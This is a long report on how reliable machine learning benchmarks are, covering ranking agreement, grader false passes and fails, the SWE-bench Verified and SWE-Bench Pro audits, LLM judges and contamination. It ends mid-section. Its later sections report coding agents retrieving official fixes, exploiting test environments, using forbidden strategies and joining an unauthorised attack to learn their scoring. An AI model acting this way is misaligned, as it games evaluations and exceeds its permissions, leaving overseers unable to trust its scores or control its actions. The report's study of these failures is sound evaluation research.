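Rankings also survived a more drastic change. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The institute calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

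Every design in that experiment learned from the same training data, but developers of language models choose different data, often in secret. One model may therefore have been trained on far more questions of a given type than another. This is a separate problem from contamination, since a model can be trained on multiple-choice science questions that aren't in the test.

*Training on the Test Task* (2024), from Hardt's group, measures how much training on the type of task in a test affects scores. It compares 56 language models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of computing power by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. This advantage vanished after the researchers gave every model the same additional training on the type of task in the test.

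Unequal preparation also makes benchmarks disagree about which models are better. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured the agreement between each pair of benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ averaged 0.52, which means that two typical benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. Benchmarks for the same skill agreed only slightly more, with an average τ of 0.55 for the two maths benchmarks.

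The researchers then trained each model on examples from a benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark. With this equal preparation, average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, meaning two benchmarks typically ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for maths it rose to 0.84.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found a similar effect with a different method of preparation. It compared a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. On the published scores, those versions led by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on the benchmark's questions. They supplied the right answer to only one question, and for the rest rewarded a model for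 giving its own most common answer. After this training, the lead almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a stronger model and kept a consistent advantage.

Equal preparation is hard to define. When Wang and Heckel prepared one model by training it on 1,000 worked examples, its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by over 16% depending on which examples they used. Their own method uses one answered question, and the choice of question changed the result by less than 1%.

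These experiments show only that rankings of models after equal preparation carry over fairly well. Zhang (2026) acknowledges in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that someone who plans to use a model without further training should look at how it performs as it is. Many buyers are in that position, and many commercial models are hard for outsiders to train further. For these buyers, the relevant agreement is closer to 0.52 than to 0.76.

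The models in the main experiment also ranged in size from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 14 billion. A model with 14 billion parameters will outscore one with 70 million on almost any test, and easy pairs like this raise the average agreement. Agreement could therefore be 88% over the whole range but much lower among close rivals, the models buyers usually have to choose between. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to agents either.

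Coding agents can rank differently on two benchmarks even when both involve programming. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2 ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model from Google, ranked ninth and sixth. Some of this difference may be noise, but a buyer who wants an agent for jobs like those in Terminal-Bench would be unwise to choose one by its SWE-bench rank.

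## When the grader is wrong

The comparisons so far did not account for the grader's errors, which are of two kinds. A false pass is an incorrect output that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct output that it rejects. Repeated runs don't remove these errors, because each run uses the same faulty test.

### How grading errors change a score

If a system's true score is the share of its outputs that are right, then

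observed score = (share of right outputs accepted × true score) + (share of wrong outputs accepted × (1 − true score))

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. A system with a true score of 50% then gets 45% + 10% = 55%, and one with a true score of 90% gets 81% + 2% = 83%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The weaker system gains because it produces many wrong outputs and the grader accepts some of them, while the stronger one loses because most of its outputs are right and the grader rejects some of those.

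Anyone who knows the two acceptance rates can work backwards from the observed score:

true score = (observed score − share of wrong outputs accepted) / (share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted)

With the same grader, an observed score of 69% implies a true score of (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70. The grader misjudged 13% of the outputs, but the observed score is only one point too low because the false fails (7% of outputs) and false passes (6%) nearly cancel out. A nearly correct score therefore doesn't show that the grader is accurate on individual outputs.

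If the grader's acceptance rates are the same for two systems, and it accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones, the better system still gets the higher expected score. Unequal rates can reverse the order. Say system A is right on 80% of items and system B on 76%, and the grader accepts 20% of the wrong outputs from either. A tends to solve problems in unusual ways, so the grader accepts only 85% of its right outputs, but 95% of B's. A then scores 72% and B scores 77%. A paired comparison would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

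### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, the source of the 500-item Verified set, shows how such errors arise even when experienced programmers write the tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it to provide more realistic tasks than the short, self-contained problems of earlier coding benchmarks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped any item in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items.

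For each item, a system receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. There are two kinds of hidden test:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They are regression tests, which check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

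A patch has to pass every test of both kinds. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, managed this on 1.96% of items.

The developers who wrote the tests were usually checking one particular fix that they already knew. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine learning library scikit-learn. A user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked why. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

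OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for such problems in 1,699 of the items, with three developers checking each one. They reported vague descriptions in 38.3% of the items and tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded an item if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the items, and it chose the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Some of that increase came from easier items, but scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

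This screening mainly guarded against false fails. The reviewers rated how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution but had no similar scale for tests that accept a wrong one, only a space for reporting other problems.

### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test items were at fault for the remaining failures. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 items that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

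The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 items to be materially flawed. In 35.5% of all items, the tests were too narrow because they required specific implementation details that a correct patch does not need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour the description never requested. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One of the narrow tests is for pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of programs. The task in the issue is to make the diagram component read type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the test file imports it by that name, which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that draws correct diagrams but gives the function another name causes an import error and counts as a failure.

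The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function "nthroot_mod" looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The human pull request fixed this bug and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two, which the description didn't mention.

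OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 items, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Flaws of this kind should be much more common among the 138 than among the rest, because OpenAI picked items that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. The tests for the other 362 items accept the solutions that o3 usually writes, but they may reject other valid solutions, and some may accept wrong ones. The audit would probably have missed items with very lenient tests, because they would look easy.

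OpenAI described the flawed items as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If all 82 were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* cites 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and DataNorth's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* gives 96.0% for a model released in July 2026. A system that scores 96% fails only 20 items, so it must pass at least 62 of the 82. It might pass them in ways that a buyer isn't trying to measure, either by guessing a function's name from the project's naming conventions or by remembering the fix from its training data, as OpenAI's probe for memorised answers suggests some models do.

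Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, that only 5% to 10% of the items were flawed. They found 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for the items that only one or two of the systems had solved, the figure would be 10%.

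A 35% flaw rate among OpenAI's 138 items would mean 48 flawed items, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found fault with a larger share of the hard items, not because they considered more of them. Laxer standards at Epoch AI don't obviously explain this, since Brand and Denain deliberately counted borderline cases, such as an item whose description mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI's reviewers may have noticed more because six engineers checked each item. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still quotes the 5–10% estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The 5–10% estimate was too low unless OpenAI's reviewers were badly mistaken.

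### Wrong patches that passed

False passes inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for all 500 items. The model first added tests for relevant code that the existing ones never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches and, whenever one passed, added a test to catch it. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests.

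The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and the runner-up took first place even though its own score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. If the new tests are right and the old ones produced no false fails, the old tests accepted 44% of the leader's wrong patches and 35% of the runner-up's. An imbalance like this can reverse a ranking, although with 500 items, neither the first agent's old lead of 1.4 points nor the runner-up's new lead of 3.2 points over it is large enough to rule out chance.

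The stronger tests had errors too. Yu and colleagues inspected them and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 items depended on details of the human fix and could reject valid alternatives. They corrected those tests before computing these scores. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django item asks for a change in how the web framework passes a database password to another program. The original tests use only text passwords, and 25 patches passed them but failed on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues count those patches as wrong, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an OpenAI reviewer might have called the new test too wide.

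Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests, found 169 false passes on the same benchmark. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own 11,041 patches, only 105 failed. How many false passes researchers find evidently depends on how thoroughly they check and how much they think a short issue implicitly asks for.

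### The replacement and its audit

In February 2026 OpenAI had also recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. Harder items don't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public items, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

One critic objected to the recommendation within a day. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen items, done with Claude's help. Many tests barely checked the requested behaviour. In an item from the flipt project, a test wrongly expected "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false. The project had made that mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the old test.

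OpenAI then did its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the public items are broken and retracts the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the original recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one broken item's description asks for a single space, but its hidden test expects two.

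An automated filter first read each item's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 items as suspicious. Two reviews of those items then ran in parallel. In one, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and studied why models had failed, repeating this several times for each item, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each item and formed their own views before consulting the AI analysis. They found 249 broken items, or 34.1%.

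The two reviews also differed on what was wrong. The engineers' categories overlapped with those of the AI review in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often thought an item had several faults. The largest difference was over tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI review. OpenAI concludes that the AI review was conservative. That is plausible, but the engineers could also have been too strict, and the audit had no independent way to determine which explanation is correct.

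Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter did not select, so both totals omit any flaws in them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that outsiders can't recompute scores on the sound items alone, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each item. The best pass rate on the public items had reached 80.3%. If 30% of them are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

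### Models as graders

Program tests can't grade essays or advice, and paying people to read every output is expensive. Many benchmarks therefore use a second language model as the grader, or "judge". A judge makes both kinds of error, so the same formula for the observed score applies.

The standard way to correct for these errors comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. People label a calibration set of outputs as right or wrong. The evaluator runs the judge on this set, measures the shares of right and wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and puts both rates into the formula for the true score.

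This works well when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether comments from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set, the model accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs as similar, and only 3 of 94 other pairs. The two rates differ by 0.84, and dividing by that difference magnifies any error in the observed rate only slightly.

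Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction with worse judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, so an answer key gave their true scores. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results for biology were as follows.

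| Model | True score | Judge's score | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 60.5% |

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the judge put it 12.7 points behind. The judge accepted most wrong outputs from both models, but it rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct outputs and accepted nearly all of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right letter through bad reasoning. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

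Correcting the scores did not reliably show which model was better. For Gemma 3, the two acceptance rates differ by only 0.094, so an error of one point in the observed score shifts the corrected score by more than ten points. With separate rates for each model, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma 3's. When Fiedler applied the judge's error rates for Qwen to both models, which requires less labelling, the estimated gap grew to 33 points in the wrong direction, and the interval excluded zero.

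Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the model's accuracy on the human-labelled outputs, then adjusts it by comparing the judge's scores on the remaining outputs with its scores on the labelled ones. If the judge is uninformative, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate rests almost entirely on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ ranked the models correctly but estimated Gemma 3's lead at about 15 points, three times the true lead. In mathematics, where both judges were more accurate and the two models were almost tied, it estimated a gap of less than a point, while the judges' uncorrected scores put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind.

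Fiedler recommends that evaluators report a judge's two error rates for every model they compare, with margins of error, and make weaker claims if the judge is poor or its rates differ between models. Measuring these rates requires human labels for each model, which reduces the savings that made a judge attractive.

People need to check some cases even when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. If a judge catches a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, its reported rate can be corrected by multiplying it by five, but a reported rate of 0% stays at 0% however many failures the judge missed.

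## Leaked answers and exploited tests

Even a grader that makes no mistakes checks only the output, not how the system produced it. Anyone who reads a pass as evidence about similar items, or about an ability, assumes that the system did the work the item calls for, such as finding the cause of a bug and repairing it. That assumption can fail in three ways:

- Contamination: the model's training data included the item or its answer.
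- Training on the format: the developer trained the model on material that resembles the test, without using the test's own items.
- Exploits: during the test, the system found the answer or a loophole in the test environment.

Recalling answers, training on a test's format and looking up answers have different effects once the test changes. Recalled answers don't help on new items. Training on the format does help on new items in the same format, so it exaggerates a model's general ability more than its accuracy on similar items. For example, newer models lost their lead on MMLU and GSM8K after equal preparation. An agent that looks up answers will keep passing wherever it can find them.

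### Testing what models remember

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so their fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect training data. OpenAI checked whether models had memorized the fixes in the same February 2026 audit that found flawed tests in the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question three models about each item: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the item's description, the human fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to try different prompts and could write the opening words of the other model's reply.

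After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the item the reply contained and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the "strong" cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

All three models reproduced details of some items. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of a description about a missing username and wrote the exact condition in the fix, which also covers a missing password.

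The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of a leaked answer. The model quoted a comment and the code below it almost word for word, but the human fix had deleted those lines. They were in the old code that every agent receives with the item, so reciting them shows only that the model had memorised part of the project. OpenAI also doesn't say how many items had strong evidence of a leak, so the probe shows that leaks exist but not how common they are.

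OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one item require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

The 31 items make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but GPT-5.2's score was not necessarily 6.2 points too high. If the other items resemble the Django one, a model that could fix the bug but had never read the release notes would have failed unfairly, so remembering the name may have prevented a wrong result. Such memory still distorts comparisons, because a model that remembers Django's history has an advantage over an equally capable one that doesn't.

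Leaked test content may also appear in a model's output while it works on a task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced requirements from the hidden tests on 9 of them, although these requirements were not in the instructions or in anything it had accessed during the task. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. The paper also cites an audit in which researchers edited a task to contradict such a requirement, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old one. This is stronger evidence of a leak than a recitation in reply to a leading question, because the remembered requirement changed what the model did.

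### How much a leak adds to a score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models (models trained to continue text, before any training as assistants) by giving them a few solved examples and a question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Counting only complete matches, it reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K. These percentages are a poor measure of how much leaked answers inflate a model's score, because a model that can recite an answer might also have been able to work it out.

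The researchers then recalculated the scores with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

Counting every question a model can recite as one it cannot solve can greatly overstate inflation. On GSM8K, this method lowered ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but the same figures imply that ERNIE passed about 87% of the questions it did not recite, compared with 92% of those it did. ERNIE may have seen some of the other questions too, so 87% could also be inflated, but 17% is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what ERNIE can do.

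Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by planting test problems in a model's training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the problems. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero, the same as for models never trained on the test.

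The largest of these models had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without having seen the answers, so nearly every correct answer had to come from memory. A leading model could solve many of the same problems without a leak, so a leak would add much less to its score.

Later training also affects how much leaked answers inflate scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fresh data diluted the effect, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that models forget leaked answers as training continues. But the forgetting may be incomplete. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that the advantage of contaminated models shrank with further training, then returned after fine-tuning on the task. A developer who finds no inflation partway through training therefore can't assume that the finished model's scores won't be inflated.

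### Fresh items of equal difficulty

The most direct way to measure score inflation is to write new items exactly as hard as the old ones and compare the scores. The main challenge is matching the difficulty. The images in the rebuilt ImageNet test set, for example, were slightly harder than the originals.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to make a new test comparable to an old one. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K, and matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8K,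 and so could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Even the inflated scores reflected some real ability. Microsoft's Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

The drops did not closely follow the evidence of leaks. The Llemma models' training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores were barely inflated. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with synthetic data, had one of the most inflated scores but showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training exposed it to GSM8K's lines of reasoning without the questions themselves. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can point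 to an answer even after a developer has removed every exact copy of the question. A developer's statement that it filtered out the test items is therefore only partly reassuring.

GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about leading models. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, applied a similar idea to AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. For each problem, a language model wrote a template with blanks, a generator to fill them with new values and a program to compute the answer. The program had to give the known answer for the original values. Human experts then checked all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME items and accepted every one. The averages for 16 models were:

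| Benchmark | Original problems | New variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as AIME but much less widely used. If the new values had lowered scores by making hard problems harder, Beyond-AIME scores should have fallen too. The smaller drop for AIME 2025, which had circulated for less time than AIME 2024, also suggests that the models were familiar with the original problems. In one failure, a model used the original problem's square grid for a variant whose grid was not square.

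The comparison is limited because each AIME year has only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, accounts for variation between models but not between problems, and a few unusually hard variants could have lowered every model's score. Cheng and colleagues partly address this by repeating the comparison with variants written by two other models, which gave drops of 12.8 and 15.1 points. The inflation was uneven enough to affect rankings, with GLM-4.6 falling from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

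One reason to test models on recent problems is that a model can't have trained on items that appeared after its training data ended. But recent problems may also be harder or easier than old ones, so a lower score on them isn't enough to show that the model had seen the old ones. Cheng and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a test that uses variants of both an older set and one published after every model's training ended. If familiarity with the older problems explains the gap, the variants should lower scores only on the older set.

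Without such controls, a large drop in score can be weak evidence of contamination. VentureBeat reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, and suggests that some mid-tier models had inflated scores on easier and possibly contaminated tests. The two benchmarks were not matched for difficulty, so harder tasks could explain the entire drop.

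The same doubt applies, less strongly, to edited versions of familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with their scores on versions that had different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the edited ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. The researchers attribute these drops to overfitting, but a changed requirement can make a task harder as well as less familiar.

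*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, controls for difficulty by comparing agents with fixed reference designs. On a building task, six models scored lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, and their scores dropped more than those of the best-known designs. About half of the extra drop was still associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases.

Conversely, a small drop in score on reworded questions can hide leaked answers. For *CleanScore* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on half of the 200 questions in an audit that compares scores on original and reworded questions. The leak moved the audit's estimate of inflation by 3.3 points, but an audit of that size could reliably detect only shifts of 5.7 points or more, so by its own rules it would have reported no contamination.

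### Answers in the test environment

OpenAI's probe for leaks found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. But the probe tested what models remembered, and an agent with internet access can look up a fix instead.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. According to the auditor, the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's own stored history. Cursor, Jain's company, makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer.

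In one task from another benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using the copy of the program installed in the test environment. The bug did not appear because that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness, which removed the project's history until grading and blocked the internet except for approved sources of software packages. The size of the drop varied between models, so no single correction would suit every model. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.4, depending on its setting.

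Opus 4.8's score fell by only 14 points under the stricter harness, even though, if the auditor was right, the agent had passed about 55% of all SWE-Bench Pro items with a retrieved fix. It could evidently have passed most of those items without retrieving the fix, either by solving them or by recalling the answer from memory, which the stricter harness does not prevent.

Some of the 14 points may not be inflation either. The stricter harness also blocks documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult. Many SWE-Bench Pro items have flawed tests, so an agent that copies the official fix sometimes passes where its own correct solution would fail.

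Cursor stands to gain from this evidence against public benchmarks, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names Cursor's own CursorBench as an example. But the stricter harness lowered the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, more than any other model's on SWE-Bench Pro, and moved it from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor published these results anyway, so promotion is probably not its only motive. Jain also warns that the size of the gaps depends on the prompts, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat.

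Exploits can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person one hour. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

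Neither rule is right, since the model might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

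Some agents have gone beyond their own test environments. METR and Redwood Research found that when agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an unauthorised attack, their most common reason was to learn how the test scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Secret test sets

After its February audit, OpenAI called for more benchmarks with privately written items. Secrecy is a good defence against contamination, but it does not stop developers from training on a test's format, and it may make loopholes harder to find. Outsiders found many of the false passes in SWE-bench Verified and some of the broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the items and run the tests. With a secret benchmark, they have to trust whoever runs it, which is harder when the operator also sells one of the models being tested, as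 Cursor does.

A neutral operator removes that conflict of interest. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a voluntary programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in which organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its road map, NIST promises a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty, and eventually hundreds of tasks, but the programme started with results from only one model.

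NIST publishes specifications for the tasks, so outsiders can criticise what a test requires and how it is scored, but they can't check whether a particular answer in the key is wrong. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and secrecy doesn't remove that limit.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps its test items private and releases a few examples that are not part of the test. The paper acknowledges that keeping the items private makes results harder to reproduce. Readers can judge the style of the items from the examples, but such a small sample could easily miss a flaw in the test.

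Delayed publication is a better compromise, because it lets outsiders find errors, even if late. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k but promised to release all of it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. In the meantime, they had to send the questions to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and could only trust the companies not to train on them. They also held in reserve a small number of finished problems that were not part of GSM1k, in case GSM1k leaked.

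## What it takes for a test to measure a named ability

If a benchmark has a sound grader and no leaked items, and a system passes most of the items without exploits, that is good evidence that the system can do similar tasks. But people often want to conclude that it has a named ability, such as reasoning, which nobody can observe in the way they can observe a pass.

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who uses X just to predict sweating only needs to know how strong the correlation is. A psychologist who says that X measures proneness to anxiety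 also has to rule out other explanations. X might measure academic ambition, for example, since ambitious students would also sweat.

If test X measures anxiety, students with high scores should seem tense to their friends, but if it measures ambition, scores should be related to career aims. Researchers establish construct validity by checking such predictions. They need to do this whenever no observable standard fully defines the quality a test is supposed to measure.

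*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for AI. Someone might conclude from a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Anyone with the textbook can check the first claim, but no set of questions settles the second, because people disagree about which questions the set should include.

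### Covering too little and rewarding too much

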